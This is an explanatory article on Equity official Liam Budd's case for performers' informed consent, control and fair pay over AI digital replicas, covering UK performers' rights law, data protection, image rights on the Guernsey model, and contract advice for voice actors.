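# Liam Budd on consent, control and pay for performers' digital replicas

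## Who is Liam Budd, and why can a performer in the UK be copied without permission?

Liam Budd is an official of Equity, the UK trade union for actors and other performers, and has led its response to artificial intelligence. He argues that a company should use AI to make a digital replica of a performer only with the performer's informed consent, under the performer's continuing control and for fair pay. A digital replica is a computer-made imitation of a real, identifiable person's voice, face, body or manner of performing. Consent is informed when the performer knows what the company will make, what it will be used for and for how long. Budd's argument starts from a gap in UK law, which gives performers rights over recordings of their work but no general right over their own voice or appearance.

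### Budd and his union

Equity has represented performers since 1930. The union reported 50,000 members in its *Evidence to the Public Bill Committee for the Employment Rights Bill* (2024), including actors, singers, dancers, comedians, puppeteers, stunt performers and voice artists, as well as directors, designers and stage managers. Most members go from one short engagement to the next, so the union has no single employer to negotiate with. Instead, it negotiates collective agreements, which are contracts with producers and broadcasters that set minimum pay and terms for everyone they cover.

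It also collects money that performers are owed after a job ends. According to Equity (2022), its distribution service paid performers more than £59.1 million in royalties and other secondary payments between late 2017 and March 2022. These payments matter to the dispute over AI because they arise when a recording is reused, and a producer who can generate a new performance may have no recording to pay for.

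The agreements do not cover the whole trade. In December 2021 Equity signed what it called the first UK agreement on minimum fees for voice artists in video games, with a single voice studio, OMUK. The deal had evidently not spread three years later, when Budd told MPs in the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) that audio and video games were more precarious than film and television because the union had no collectively bargained agreements there. In November 2026, *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reported that the union had won collective AI terms for film and television, widening their lead over audio and games.

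Before he took up this bargaining work, Budd was a Policy Officer at the union, where he led the campaign "Stop AI Stealing the Show", according to a University of Reading profile, *Liam Budd*. In 2023 the podcast The Last Human Voice introduced him as Industrial Officer for Audio and New Media. By December 2024, when he appeared before the committee, he was Industrial Official for Recorded Media. The Reading profile lists the same post and describes his work as settling workplace problems and negotiating and enforcing agreements in voiceover, audiobooks, radio commercials, video games and digital cloning. Because the profile is undated, it is weak evidence that he still held the job in December 2026.

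### From recording to replica

Cloning a performer usually begins with an AI system that can already produce human speech or video. Mathilde Pavis and Dominic Lees (2025) divide the process into four stages in *AI human avatars*. Pavis is a lawyer who specialises in AI and performers' rights, and her name comes up throughout this dispute.

1. The company chooses a cloning tool, either off the shelf or purpose-built. The provider's terms of service often determine who will control the data, the model and the results.
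2. It gathers material that captures the performer, such as photographs, video, audio or a motion-capture scan, and converts it to a format the tool accepts. The conversion may create a biometric template, a lasting file of the person's identifying features.
3. It fine-tunes the system, which means calibrating it on that material until it reproduces this one person accurately. The company now has a fine-tuned model that it can keep.
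4. Someone prompts the model, and it generates speech or video that the performer never gave. Another actor can also supply the words or movements, which the system then renders in the performer's likeness.

Martin Adams, co-founder of Metaphysic, which made Tom Hanks look younger and older in the film *Here*, told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the technology for replicating performers required less and less data. One performer wrote to Equity about an AI company that had asked for 30 minutes of audio, in a variety of narration styles, as an audition. The performer could see no reason for so much unless the company meant to use it without paying.

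The fine-tuned model lasts, so agreeing to the making of a replica is separate from agreeing to its reuse. Another performer told Equity that a large production had required a 3D body scan for visual effects. The performer had signed non-disclosure agreements before learning that the production could reproduce the scan for other purposes and in related media. The production needed the performer to be present for the scan, but not for any later use of it.

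Training a general model is different again. A developer uses recordings of a great many people to teach the system to generate speech or moving figures of any kind, and the output may not resemble any one of them. Pavis and Lees use "AI training" only for this, not for fine-tuning on an individual. Paul W Fleming, Equity's general secretary, makes a similar distinction for bargaining purposes. Speaking to PoliticsHome, he distinguished data-scraping, where performers do not get even a day's fee, from work in which somebody pays them to be scanned or recorded.

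### What the 1988 Act covers

Performers' rights come from Part 2 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 and are separate from the copyright that authors and producers hold. Under section 182, recording a live performance or broadcasting it live without the performer's consent infringes those rights. Under section 182A, copying a recording of the whole or a substantial part of a performance without consent, directly or indirectly, also infringes them, except when the copy is for private and domestic use.

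Both sections depend on a recording. If an actor has narrated an audiobook, a website that duplicates the file without consent infringes the actor's rights. An impressionist can read a different book in the actor's voice without infringing those rights, because the product contains nothing the actor recorded. Under the Act, a voice clone reading that other book is in much the same position. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that a performer is unlikely to be able to rely on performers' rights when AI generates a new performance, since "the protected performance is not present in the output". Equity had argued the same in 2022, writing that AI synthesis reproduces a performance without generating either a "recording" or a "copy".

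Pavis gave MPs the historical reason. Legislators considered imitation when they drew up these rights, internationally in the 1960s and 1980s and for the UK in 1988, but the worst they could foresee was a tribute act or a soundalike, which threatened nobody's living and might even flatter the performer. Software that imitates performers at scale has a different economic effect.

The legal gap is narrower than "copied without permission" suggests. Fine-tuning requires recordings, and adding a recording to a dataset ordinarily means copying it, so section 182A may well apply at that stage even where it doesn't cover the output. Pavis told the committee that UK law clearly required consent for commercial data mining but was less clear about the output. She also thought that if a tool was built on unlicensed data, what it generates would probably infringe too.

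In practice, the performer may be unable to use this right. Much training takes place in countries with more permissive law, and the UK Government had anecdotal evidence that performers often transfer their rights to the producer, who then decides whether to act. On this reading, the Act is most useful against making a replica and general training, which both copy recordings, and least useful against reuse, where the model generates the output without copying a recording.

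Other branches of intellectual property law add little protection. Copyright in a film or sound recording initially belongs to the producer, or to the producer and director, and does not cover the voice in it. A performer can in theory register a clip of their voice as a trade mark, but the protection depends on the words spoken in that clip. To succeed in passing off, the common-law claim against a trader who misrepresents goods as someone else's, a performer must show an established reputation, a misleading presentation and damage. A star might meet those conditions, but a jobbing voice artist probably would not. No court has yet tried a passing-off claim over a digital replica.

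Benjamin Field's company, Deep Fusion Films, licensed the late Michael Parkinson's voice and cloned it for the series *Virtually Parkinson*. Field compared the UK with American states that have likeness laws and told MPs, "In the UK, you can do anything." That overstates the case, because data protection law forbids some things, but his point was that nothing required another producer to get a licence.

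### Data protection and contract

Data protection law can cover a replica that performers' rights miss, because it protects the person rather than the recording. Recordings of an identifiable voice or face are personal data under the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and biometric templates often are too. Its weakness is enforcement. Equity told the government that the courts were not properly enforcing these rules for performers, and the collecting society for audiovisual performers said the regulator needed adequate resources to act.

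A contract can settle far more, such as which uses are allowed, for how long and at what fee, but it binds only the people who sign it. Contracts authorising synthesis are already possible, as Field's licence for the Parkinson voice shows, so Equity went too far in 2022 when it wrote that performers without new rights were "unable to form contracts" of this kind. Those performers do lack a claim against someone who copies them without a contract, and the bargaining strength that such a claim would bring.

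Contracts can also strip performers of the protection their rights do give them, as Pavis told the committee. A buy-out clause transfers all rights in a performance, often for ever and for technologies not yet invented. Wolters Kluwer's *Performers' rights in the age of generative AI* explains that performers in the UK are exposed because they can assign their economic rights to a producer with no mechanism for getting them back. They can also waive their moral rights, which are the rights to a credit and to object to distortion of the work. Streaming services especially are increasingly offering buy-outs as standard.

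A performer with a grievance can turn to the 1988 Act, the GDPR or contract, but Pavis told MPs that the three fit together badly. The 1988 Act deals with recorded performances. For a voice or face, the performer must rely on the GDPR, which "was not designed for that". Contract is largely unregulated. These bodies of law can conflict over a fine-tuned voice model. Its provider will often claim it under copyright, contract or trade secrecy, but the model contains the performer's biometric data, in which the performer has privacy rights. Pavis and Lees find no legal certainty about how to balance the provider's claims against the performer's rights.

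They illustrate the consequences with a Scottish case. In early 2025 the train operator ScotRail introduced an AI voice for its announcements, supplied by the company ReadSpeaker. It turned out to be a clone of the actor Gayanne Potter's voice, used, by their account, without her knowledge or consent. The confusion also exposed ScotRail, as the buyer, to possible litigation and damage to its reputation.

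Pavis has a stake in reform, since Equity adopted her proposals in 2022 and she founded a consultancy that advises on digital cloning. But the UK Government read the Act the same way after a consultation that drew 11,520 responses. Film and television producers told it that existing law gave people enough control if properly enforced. Their objection concerns the remedies as a whole more than the reach of performers' rights. In late November 2026 Equity was still petitioning ministers, through Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, for personality rights, meaning legal rights over one's own appearance, voice and manner.

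### The 2021–22 survey

Equity surveyed performers about AI from 30 November 2021 to 4 January 2022, almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, and received 430 responses. Of the respondents, 65% thought AI threatened employment in the performing arts, as did 93% of the audio artists. Among all respondents, 93% supported new legal protection to stop AI from reproducing a performance without the performer's consent.

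Equity does not explain how it recruited the 430 respondents. The union then had over 47,000 members, so even if every respondent belonged to it, fewer than one in a hundred members took part. People already worried about AI also had the most reason to answer, so the percentages are not a reliable guide to the profession. Some come from very small groups. Equity reported that 79% of performers who had done AI work had not fully understood their rights before signing, but only 18% of the sample, about 77 people, had done such work.

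The written answers are more useful, because a few credible accounts are enough to show that a practice exists. One voice artist took part in a recording without knowing it was for voice synthesis. Another could not learn the client's name until after signing a contract that gave away all rights. The survey cannot show how common such jobs were. Equity (2026) published a newer survey, which again found strong support for AI protections.

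### "Stop AI Stealing the Show"

The campaign report that Equity issued in April 2022 opens with the survey. UKTN's *UK arts union 'ready' to strike if AI agreements aren't reached* (2024) dates the campaign's launch to June 2022. Alongside its demands on government, the union promised to negotiate AI terms into its own agreements and to give members educational tools, which later grew into its AI toolkit.

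Equity's main legal demand, following Pavis, was for Parliament to change the 1988 Act so that the synthesis of a live performance would count as a "recording" under section 182, and the synthesis of a recorded one as a "copy" under section 182A. Failing that, it wanted a separate right to control the reproduction of performances. It also asked ministers to implement the Beijing Treaty, a 2012 agreement on audiovisual performances, because performers' moral rights in the UK covered only the sound of a performance and not the picture. It wanted rules from the EU's 2019 copyright directive that entitled performers to information about the use of their work, and to more money if their original pay proved disproportionately low.

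The broadest request was for image rights that would outlast the performer's death, with a public register like Guernsey's. In Guernsey, a registered image becomes property that the owner can license or assign. Such a right would give performers the claim against strangers that they lack, but unless Parliament limited its transfer, they could lose it too through a buy-out clause.

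## What does Budd argue, and how well does the argument hold up?

Budd put his case most fully on 11 December 2024, in evidence to the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *British film and high-end television* (2024) inquiry. He told MPs that AI developers had taken intellectual property on a large scale, that performers were losing work, income and privacy, and that stopping this would take new law and union bargaining. But he had also written, in a July 2023 article for voiceover artists, that AI could benefit the industry if companies applied it ethically and worked with unions.

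### Lost work, income and privacy

Budd began with displacement, saying that members were competing with generative systems that developers had trained on their performances without consent. He said this most affected audio artists and supporting artists (extras). In an earlier interview reported by ArtsProfessional, he named e-learning narration, automated phone menus and call-waiting messages as the work most at risk. Those jobs carry little prestige, but they can make up a large part of a voice artist's income.

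Budd gave MPs no count of the jobs lost. The 93% figure for audio artists that he has cited elsewhere, from Equity's survey, measures worry rather than job losses. The Wolters Kluwer article, which Equity's Laurence Bouvard co-wrote, accepts that people can overhype AI and leaves open whether it will ever replace performers cheaply. Nick Lynes runs Flawless, a company whose software changes an actor's dialogue after filming and matches lips to a foreign-language dub. He told the same hearing that synthetic audio could not yet reproduce the full range of a performance. That is compatible with Budd's narrower claim, since a call-waiting message doesn't need that range.

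Budd argued that performers license or assign their rights project by project and often rely on secondary payments, which a replica can cut off. One survey respondent told Equity that global companies had used their voice for six months in advertising for cars and home products without paying them anything. The respondent did not mention cloning, but cloning makes the same loss easier to cause.

The privacy harm needs the least proof. Budd told MPs that performers were more vulnerable than authors because the material at stake was their own image, voice or likeness. A person can suffer this harm without losing any money. For example, another respondent, a performer, reported that someone had put the faces of their famous friends into pornography.

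### Why consent, control and pay go together

In his evidence, Budd said that producers already accepted the principles of consent and compensation. He gave control more prominence in his 2023 article, where he called for performers to have enough legal protection to control the exploitation of their voices. Consent, compensation and control overlap, but each addresses a problem that the other two don't solve.

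Requiring consent lets a performer refuse. "Many members won't want to," Budd said of AI work in The Conversation's *Actors are really worried about the use of AI by movie studios*, published during the Hollywood strike of 2023. A compulsory licensing scheme could pay every performer well without letting any of them refuse. One survey respondent described a client who did not want to return to a television show. The production faked an appearance with computer graphics and paid the client nothing. A fee would have compensated the client, but the production would still have overridden their refusal.

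Control still matters after a performer consents. A narrator who agrees to voice a safety course may object when the clone turns up in a gambling advertisement. Budd complained that AI contracts often took rights for ever without explaining where or how the client would use the voice. Nobody can give informed consent to a use that the contract doesn't describe, so real consent depends partly on limits on purpose and time.

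Pay needs its own rule because how much performers gain from being able to refuse depends on their bargaining power. A star who can block each new use can charge for it, but a newcomer who expects to lose the job by asking for more will probably take what the company offers. Budd wrote that one-off payments often ignored the possibility that a voice would appear in thousands of projects. Equity had no set rates for AI voice work at the time, so it could only give members general guidance on the offers they received.

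The same inequality threatens consent, since a performer with little bargaining power may accept whatever terms are offered. The Conversation found that actors felt obliged to sign away their rights in all media for ever. During the strike, the American studios said that their offer required performers' consent for digital replicas. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, negotiating for the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, replied that the offer would let companies scan background performers for one day's pay and use the scans for ever, in any project. The two accounts conflict, but a performer who signed a broad consent form on the day of the scan could meet the studios' requirement and still give companies the unlimited use that Crabtree-Ireland described.

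Budd would restrict what contracts can take from performers, through union minimums and rights that performers cannot waive. Pavis told MPs that the law already makes some unfair terms unenforceable for consumers, employees and even businesses, and that Parliament could do the same for artists. These limits would stop a performer who wanted to sell everything for a large sum from doing so, though few of Equity's members are likely to get that offer. Without the limits, a consent rule would mainly protect people who could already afford to refuse.

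### Image rights on the Guernsey model

Budd asked for strong image rights and pointed to Guernsey for inspiration. The island's law, in force since December 2012, lets a person register a "personality" and gives the registered owner exclusive rights over the images associated with it. The Guernsey Registry's *What are Image Rights* lists voice, face, gestures and mannerisms among the attributes covered. Such a right could cover a voice clone reading a new book, which UK performers' rights probably do not.

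An owner still has a good deal to prove. According to a law firm's briefing reproduced in Comsure's *Image rights in Guernsey* (2012), infringement requires using a protected image for commercial or financial benefit without the owner's consent. The use must also be likely to confuse the public, or else exploit or damage the person's reputation without due cause. A protected image must have actual or potential value and be distinctive, meaning that a wide or relevant section of the public somewhere in the world associates it with the person.

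If the owner has registered the particular image, the court presumes that it has value and is distinctive unless the other side proves otherwise. That would help a jobbing voice artist more than a passing-off claim does. However, the artist would have to register first, then renew the personality registration every ten years and the registration of each image every three.

Ownership is a bigger difficulty, because an owner can assign Guernsey image rights in a signed document, and the registered owner need not be the person depicted. James Earl, a sports lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expected people to assign them to companies. Immediately before Budd recommended Guernsey's law, Pavis had urged MPs not to make any new right transferable, because distributors, media companies and platforms would acquire it and "will be running the show". Guernsey's law has the weakness Pavis described. It also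 protects people's use of their own image only where they have not agreed otherwise.

Budd's proposal does not depend on the right being assignable. Parliament could copy Guernsey's list of protected attributes and forbid assignment, so that a performer could license a replica for a stated use but not sell the underlying right. Budd did not tell MPs whether he would accept this change. If assignment were allowed, image rights could give studios a new asset and leave performers no better off.

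Broad rights could also restrict parody, biography and satire. Guernsey allows fair dealing for news reporting, commentary, satire, research and the arts. According to Pinsent Masons, the use must generally also follow honest practices and must not, without due cause, harm the person's reputation or take unfair advantage of it. Satirists often intend to harm a reputation, so their protection could depend on what a court accepts as due cause.

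Budd did not discuss exceptions in his evidence. A UK statute could allow most satire by requiring consent only for realistic replicas, not for impressions or caricature. Biography is harder because a replica can be both a legitimate way to tell a life story and a substitute for a performance that somebody would otherwise have paid for. Field told MPs about one biographical documentary, *Gerry Anderson: A Life Uncharted*, that used deepfake technology.

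### Moral rights, data protection and old contracts

Budd wanted the government to implement the Beijing Treaty and extend moral rights to audiovisual performances. The UK signed the treaty in 2013, according to an announcement carried by Startup Overseas. The government acknowledged in a later consultation that the UK must introduce moral rights for film and television before it can ratify the treaty. Ministers were still "considering options", according to a corrected answer the UK Parliament published in May 2025.

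He also asked that performers be unable to waive these rights by contract. Performers in the UK can already waive their existing moral rights, so without that condition, producers could ask for a waiver of the extended rights in every new agreement. The reform would probably do most for performers whose recorded work is altered. One survey respondent said that a production had dubbed their voice without consent and made the performance look terrible. A performance generated from scratch distorts no particular recording, so it may fall outside moral rights, just as it falls outside performers' other rights. The treaty therefore complements image rights but cannot replace them.

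On data protection, Budd asked for enforcement of the existing rules and a clear account of how they relate to intellectual property. This is his most modest proposal because it creates no new right, and it would help performers who are not famous. It also has industry support. Martin Adams of Metaphysic, who trained as an intellectual property and privacy lawyer, told MPs that nobody had clearly settled who owns the data behind a person's likeness. He wanted Parliament to regulate that area "with some aggression".

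Budd wanted the law to stop companies from treating contracts signed before generative AI as permission to train AI on existing recordings. Two months later, Equity wrote to the BBC, ITV, Disney, Pact and others about content owners licensing their catalogues to AI companies. In Deadline's *UK Actors Union Threatens Court Action To BBC, ITV, Disney & Pact* (2025), Budd called what had happened "industrial scale theft of our members' data".

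That charge fits scraping better than licensing. Pavis told MPs that whether a producer can license footage for training depends on the contract. If the performer transferred rights for only one film, the producer did not acquire that right, but a buy-out clause may have included it even if the performer did not foresee the use. By asking for "legal certainty", Budd implicitly accepts that some old contracts are ambiguous. A law that narrowed them would take away rights that producers may believe they bought, although the fee cannot have reflected a use that neither side had in mind.

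### The argument over a training opt-out

An opt-out exception would let developers train AI on copyright works without a licence unless the rights holder objected. Budd told MPs that this would be "catastrophic" and was not feasible, and that ministers should abandon the idea. The Stage's *Government urged to rethink catastrophic data mining exemption plans* described an open letter in which Equity's audio committee opposed a similar earlier proposal to let third parties mine publicly available recordings for free.

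Other witnesses supplied most of the reasoning. Ed Newton-Rex, chief executive of Fairly Trained, had organised a statement against unlicensed training that drew more than 36,000 signatures. He argued mainly that legal copies of a work appear across the internet on sites its creator does not control, so an objection attached to the creator's own copy does not cover the others. He added that most people miss the chance to opt out when they have one. Pavis said that studies in the EU, which has an opt-out scheme, showed scrapers ignoring rights holders' objections.

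Pavis also thought an opt-out would probably breach the UK's treaty obligations. Under the "three-step test", an exception to copyright or performers' rights must apply only in limited circumstances, not conflict with the normal commercial use of the work and not unduly burden the rights holder. She cited no ruling, and EU lawmakers evidently thought their own scheme acceptable. The argument from copies is stronger because it does not depend on how a court would read a treaty. A future system might recognise a work wherever it appeared and apply the rights holder's objection to every copy, but Newton-Rex said no existing scheme could do this.

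The right to object may also belong to the producer who holds a performer's rights, rather than to the performer. An actor could oppose AI training while the studio that holds the rights sells access to the film. Budd feared that the government's forthcoming consultation would concentrate on copyright owners and leave out performers, but it included questions on both personality rights and changes to performers' rights, according to Harbottle & Lewis' *AI, deepfakes and the protection of personality rights*.

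The case for an exception is that AI companies need large amounts of material and want to avoid negotiating for all of it. Newton-Rex replied that many developers already license their data, and that AI for science or medicine does not need unlicensed creative work. His first point shows that licensing is possible, but not that every developer could afford to license enough data for the largest models.

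### Why bargaining is not enough

Budd told MPs that the film and television industry could settle much by itself through its established collective bargaining. He does not expect Parliament to write the terms of every acting job. According to a 2025 Equity article in the Morning Star, collective agreements cover 95% of UK film and television production. Budd hoped for AI terms early in 2025, but Creamer did not report an agreement until November 2026.

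Games and audio have no equivalent. In February 2024 Budd told UKTN that companies making AI content had no central body for a union to negotiate with, and that each offered different terms. Equity had held introductory talks with the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs and similar firms, but a deal with one would not bind its competitors. Fleming complained to PoliticsHome that nobody in video games was getting continuing payments for their voice or likeness. Budd asked the committee for a separate inquiry into the games industry.

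Pavis told MPs that losses in games and commercials could shrink the pool of talent available to film, because many people in independent film support themselves with paid work in those sectors. She also pointed to France, where a contract over intellectual property is enforceable only if it meets a list of legal requirements. These requirements have improved practice in areas with no union representation, and Budd wants UK law to do the same.

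Law also matters where bargaining is strong, because an agreement with Pact binds producers but not a developer who scrapes their programmes. Budd therefore wanted the government to encourage AI models built on lawfully and ethically sourced data. Producers could then use those models without undermining their agreement with the union.

### What the AI companies told MPs

The three company witnesses at the hearing accepted most of Budd's principles. Lynes named copyright, consent and compensation as the main issues. He also expected more places to adopt laws that would stop companies from endlessly generating new performances from a library of old ones without credit or pay. He disagreed with Budd about timing, because the technology was changing fast and he thought hasty legislation would be dangerous. Meanwhile, distributors were holding back for fear of copyright claims, and unions were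 strong enough to influence how companies behaved.

Lynes had also built a form of consent into his software. When a production changes a line of dialogue, the system sends the new version to the actor through an app. The actor can watch it and press a button to consent, or record the line again and send it back. This gives the actor more control than a general signature at the start of a job, because the consent covers a specific use. But the system protects only actors whose producers choose to use it, and an actor who fears losing the next job may press the button anyway.

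Field disagreed with Lynes about delay. He said industry bodies had spent 18 months to two years agreeing their principles and now needed legislation to back them up. Field had chosen to get a licence for Michael Parkinson's voice in *Virtually Parkinson*. The case is good evidence that seeking permission is feasible for a production. It is weaker evidence about continuing control, since Parkinson had died and could not approve what the replica went on to say.

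Newton-Rex's evidence also weakens the case for waiting. He said investors in the United States tell AI companies not to waste time on licensing while the law is unsettled. Uncertainty can make distributors cautious, because they risk a lawsuit on release, but it can make developers bolder, because they gain by moving first. Lynes was describing distributors, but Budd's members are also exposed to developers.

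Adams proposed that a production generating a scene from an actor's scan should pay as though the actor had come back for a reshoot, a principle he credited to SAG-AFTRA's agreement with the studios. Budd could use this rule. It works well when everyone knows how many days the reshoot would have taken, but it is harder to apply to a cloned voice that narrates thousands of short courses, most of which nobody would have booked the performer to record.

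All three companies sell services that depend on permission, so they had a commercial interest in rules that would burden less careful competitors. Their evidence shows that Budd's principles are workable for professional film and television, but not that the wider AI industry accepts them. Field conceded that people making programmes on their own computers would not follow the guidelines.

### Characters modelled on nobody

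Budd's remedies fit a replica of an identifiable person much better than a synthetic character, because image rights give nobody a claim over a face and voice that resemble no one. Synthetic characters already compete with performers. International Business Times UK's *Tilly Norwood Interview Reveals 'Misaligned' Is an All-AI Cast Film With Humans* (2026) described a planned feature whose entire cast is computer-made.

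Control over training would give performers some influence, because a developer would need permission to use the recordings behind such characters. But the developer would need it only from enough performers to build the system. In a 2025 letter, Equity described productive conversations with companies that hire its members specifically to create training material. Even if those members consent and receive a fair fee, performers who refused can still lose work to the resulting model.

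Before SAG-AFTRA's most recent negotiations, Crabtree-Ireland pushed for financial penalties that would cancel the savings a studio makes by using synthetic performers, according to Duke University. The penalties would reduce the incentive to replace actors, whether or not the synthetic performer resembled a real person, but they would also raise costs for productions that could not otherwise afford a large cast. Budd proposed nothing similar to the committee. His case is therefore strongest on privacy and payment for replicas, and weakest on displacement, the harm he put first.

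## What do Equity's vision statement, model clauses and guidance tell performers to do?

Equity advises performers to find out how a company will use a recording before they sign, to limit the contract to those uses, and to keep a right to more money if the company uses the recording in other ways. The union published this advice in June 2023 as an AI toolkit, which it developed with Mathilde Pavis for members who had to negotiate under the law at the time.

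Televisual attributed the launch to a "huge" increase in members asking the union for advice and legal representation, and to the government's choice of "light touch" regulation with a voluntary code of practice on copyright and AI. The code was meant to help AI firms get access to copyright works and to protect rights holders through measures such as labelling AI output, but it would have been little help to a voice artist about to sign a contract.

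*How the UK's performers union is protecting actors against AI* (Walfisz, 2023) quoted Budd, then Equity's Industrial Official for New Media, as saying the union was giving members "the tools they need to safeguard their legal rights" and "setting out new industry standards". The second claim was an ambition, because a union's template becomes a standard only when companies adopt it. Budd called for government regulation in the same statement, and Pavis described the toolkit as "a very good, but temporary, solution" until the law changed.

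British Theatre Guide listed four documents in the toolkit:

- a vision statement on the ethical use of AI in the entertainment industry
- a template contract for performance cloning, which is Equity's term for using AI to reproduce or imitate a performer's work
- model clauses against cloning without consent
- a template take-down notice for performers whose intellectual property rights a website or platform has infringed

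### The vision statement and the letter on AI training

ArtsProfessional described the vision statement as setting out how the entertainment industry can use AI ethically, but did not reproduce its principles. That description shows that Equity was not asking for a ban on AI.

Equity stated its principles for AI training in an open letter to the industry in February 2025. A link in a UK Parliament document shows that the union keeps the letter with the toolkit on its website. Deadline reported that the letter went to Audible and to UKIE, the video games trade body, as well as to the broadcasters and Pact. Equity therefore made the same demands of audio and games companies, with which it had no collective agreements, as it did of the film and television companies it already bargained with.

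The union wanted all use of its members' past, present and future work to be based on "informed consent, transparency and compensation". Consent and compensation match two of Budd's three demands. Transparency supports both, because a performer who doesn't know about a use cannot refuse it or set a price for it.

Control is missing from that list, perhaps because it is hard to exercise over a general AI model. A performer can approve each new script for a clone of their own voice, but a developer can't realistically ask every performer in a training set to approve everything the model generates. Any control therefore has to come from the terms on which the developer gets the recordings.

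Equity argued that content owners were exploiting past recordings "in new ways that have not been contemplated until now". It relied on performers' rights and data protection law, and said it would go to court if necessary.

The letter followed the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which proposed a "copyright-cleared" set of British media for training AI. But a broadcaster could clear a drama with all its copyright owners and still not have the cast's permission.

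### Permitting a clone or keeping AI out

The template contract is for performers who have agreed to cloning work. Equity wrote it in response to problems members had reported. According to ArtsProfessional, some artists had recorded their voices for major AI voice developers, supposedly for research. They then found they had assigned their rights to an end client, who could use the voice or a synthetic copy of it commercially.

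A cloning contract therefore needs to name the client and describe the purpose. It also needs an end date, because the fine-tuned model will keep working long after the session. If the performer wants to approve what the clone says, the contract has to state whether approval covers each script or only broad categories such as advertising and politics.

Some companies have built products around this kind of permission. Martin Adams told the Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Metaphysic's service could scan a person, manage the data and let productions use it only in specific instances. Such a system could help a performer enforce a limit on what the scan is used for, provided the client had no other copy of it.

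Payment for the session should be separate from payment for use, since the client may generate far more speech than the performer recorded. One model is that of the musician Grimes, who released an AI version of their voice and split the royalties with people who made songs with it (Lewis Silkin, 2023). Royalties suit songs that earn money individually, but a fee per video or finished hour would be easier to calculate for training videos that a company shows only to its own staff.

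The contract must also cover data deletion. A client that deletes the original audio but keeps the fine-tuned model can still generate the performer's voice, so a useful deletion term includes the recordings, any biometric template and the model, and requires the client to confirm in writing that it has deleted them all.

A performer adds the model clauses against cloning to an ordinary contract, such as one for narrating an audiobook, so that the client cannot treat permission to record as permission to clone. The template contract, by contrast, licenses cloning. The two are easy to confuse, and Walfisz described the template itself as protection against cloning. A performer who made the same mistake could sign the template to prevent a clone and end up authorising one.

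In Australia, MEAA's *Protecting performers’ image and work from unauthorised AI use* recommends similar clauses, which bar a production from using a performer's digitised image or work beyond the agreed job. The union pointed to a YouTube animation with AI voice-overs "trained" on earlier episodes that its members had recorded. MEAA claims only that its clauses will "reduce the likelihood" of such use, which is realistic for a contract.

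A protective clause may not be enough if the rest of the contract stays the same. If one paragraph forbids cloning but another transfers all rights in all technologies, the client could argue that the transfer permits cloning, and the performer might need a court to settle the dispute. It is safer to narrow the transfer as well, or to state that the protective clause overrides it.

### Reading a contract before signing it

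Under Equity's guidance, as Lewis Silkin summarised it, performers should first find out how widely the client will use their voice or likeness and where the performance will appear, such as on a website, in an app or on social media. They should give the client permission for an agreed scope of work and keep the right to be paid for anything beyond it.

The union also tells members to ask how the client will create the work, and to be wary of unusual requests such as recording over the phone. Benjamin Field of Deep Fusion Films told MPs that a caller could record someone's voice without identifying themselves, then sell the data to a third party. A job by phone may be legitimate, but the performer should know the company's name and purpose before supplying any audio.

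A buy-out clause can permit AI use without mentioning AI. Pavis gave the committee the example of a transfer of "all rights in perpetuity for all applicable terms, technologies and uses". "In perpetuity" means for ever. Performers also have reason to question references to future technologies or all media, and waivers of moral rights.

Performers who "assign" their rights transfer ownership of them, while those who "license" their rights keep ownership and give the client permission to use them. A licence can still be dangerously broad if it is permanent and lets the client pass the permission to anyone else.

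Performers also use "buy-out" for deals much more limited than a single payment for every future use of a voice, such as a single payment for three years' use of one advert. Mandy's *Acting Contracts* explains that buy-outs are common in commercials but should state a fixed term. MEAA's standard contracts for streaming and television commercials have three-year limits, though the parties can negotiate longer ones.

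The best time for performers to ask Equity for help is before signing a contract, when an adviser can still suggest new wording for the draft. Equity offers members advice on their rights at work and access to legal support. After signing, an adviser can only help the performer interpret the contract, challenge it or persuade the client to change it.

### An invented example: £500 for all rights

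Suppose a company offers a voice actor £500 to narrate one online safety course, under a contract that grants the company "all rights, for ever, in all technologies". The actor expects a morning's work and has no objection to the course.

Under that clause, the company could reuse the recording in other courses or sell it to an advertising agency. It could argue that it may also license the recording for AI training or use it to make a clone. The company would normally need the actor's consent to copy the recording for those purposes, but the actor may have given up that protection by signing. If a clone narrated 100 courses, the fee would work out at £5 a course.

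The actor would still have data protection rights. A transfer of performers' rights does not by itself give the company a lawful basis for processing biometric data. But the actor would have to pursue the company, and the signed contract would make that harder.

The table compares the offer with two alternatives that apply Equity's advice. The job and the terms are invented, and the terms do not reproduce the union's wording.

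| | The company's offer | Recording only | Recording and clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Anything, by the company or a buyer | One named safety course | The company's own safety courses |
| Duration | For ever | Three years | One year, renewable only if the actor agrees |
| AI | Arguably any training or cloning | No training or cloning | One clone, with the actor approving each script |
| Pay | £500 once | £500, plus a new fee for further use | £500 for the session, plus a fee for each course |
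| Data | No limits | No use beyond the course | Company deletes the recordings and the model at the end |

If the company refuses these changes, the actor should ask why it needs the broad rights. It may be using a standard contract and have no plans for AI, so it would lose little by excluding cloning and training. Lewis Silkin advised brands to make clear from the outset how they would use a performance, and to get written approval before using a known performer's voice or likeness. The actor can present the changes as protection for both sides.

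A company that wants a clone must decide whether to pay for one. The actor might accept a longer licence for a higher fee, but should be careful about giving up limits on the clone's purpose and resale, because those are hard to recover later. If the company still won't change its terms, the actor can take the draft contract to Equity, turn down the work or accept the risk.

Some clients refuse to change their terms. The *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* (2026) describes a major studio that offered contracts to child voice actors on a long-running animated series. A clause allowed the studio to use AI to put a child's voice in all the franchise's commercial assets, and the studio would not remove it. The letter gives only the critics' side, but it shows that a voluntary model clause cannot make a studio negotiate when the studio can hire someone else. A family that refused the contract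 would lose the job.

An actor who signs anyway should keep the contract, the brief and any emails about the intended use. Those records could help in a dispute over what the parties agreed.

### Asking a company what personal data it holds

A performer who suspects that a company has kept or reused their voice can make a subject access request under Article 15 of the UK GDPR. They can email the company to ask for the personal data it holds about them, and may have to prove their identity. The company usually cannot charge a fee and must normally reply within one month, or within three months if the request is complex.

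The reply should include a copy of the data and explain why the company is using it, how long it expects to keep it and who has received it. If the company did not collect the data from the performer, it should also say what it knows about the source. A precise request gets a more useful answer, so a voice artist might give the date of the session and ask about the raw recordings, any voice model made from them and any transfer to an AI developer. The list of recipients could reveal the end client to the artists who thought they were recording for research.

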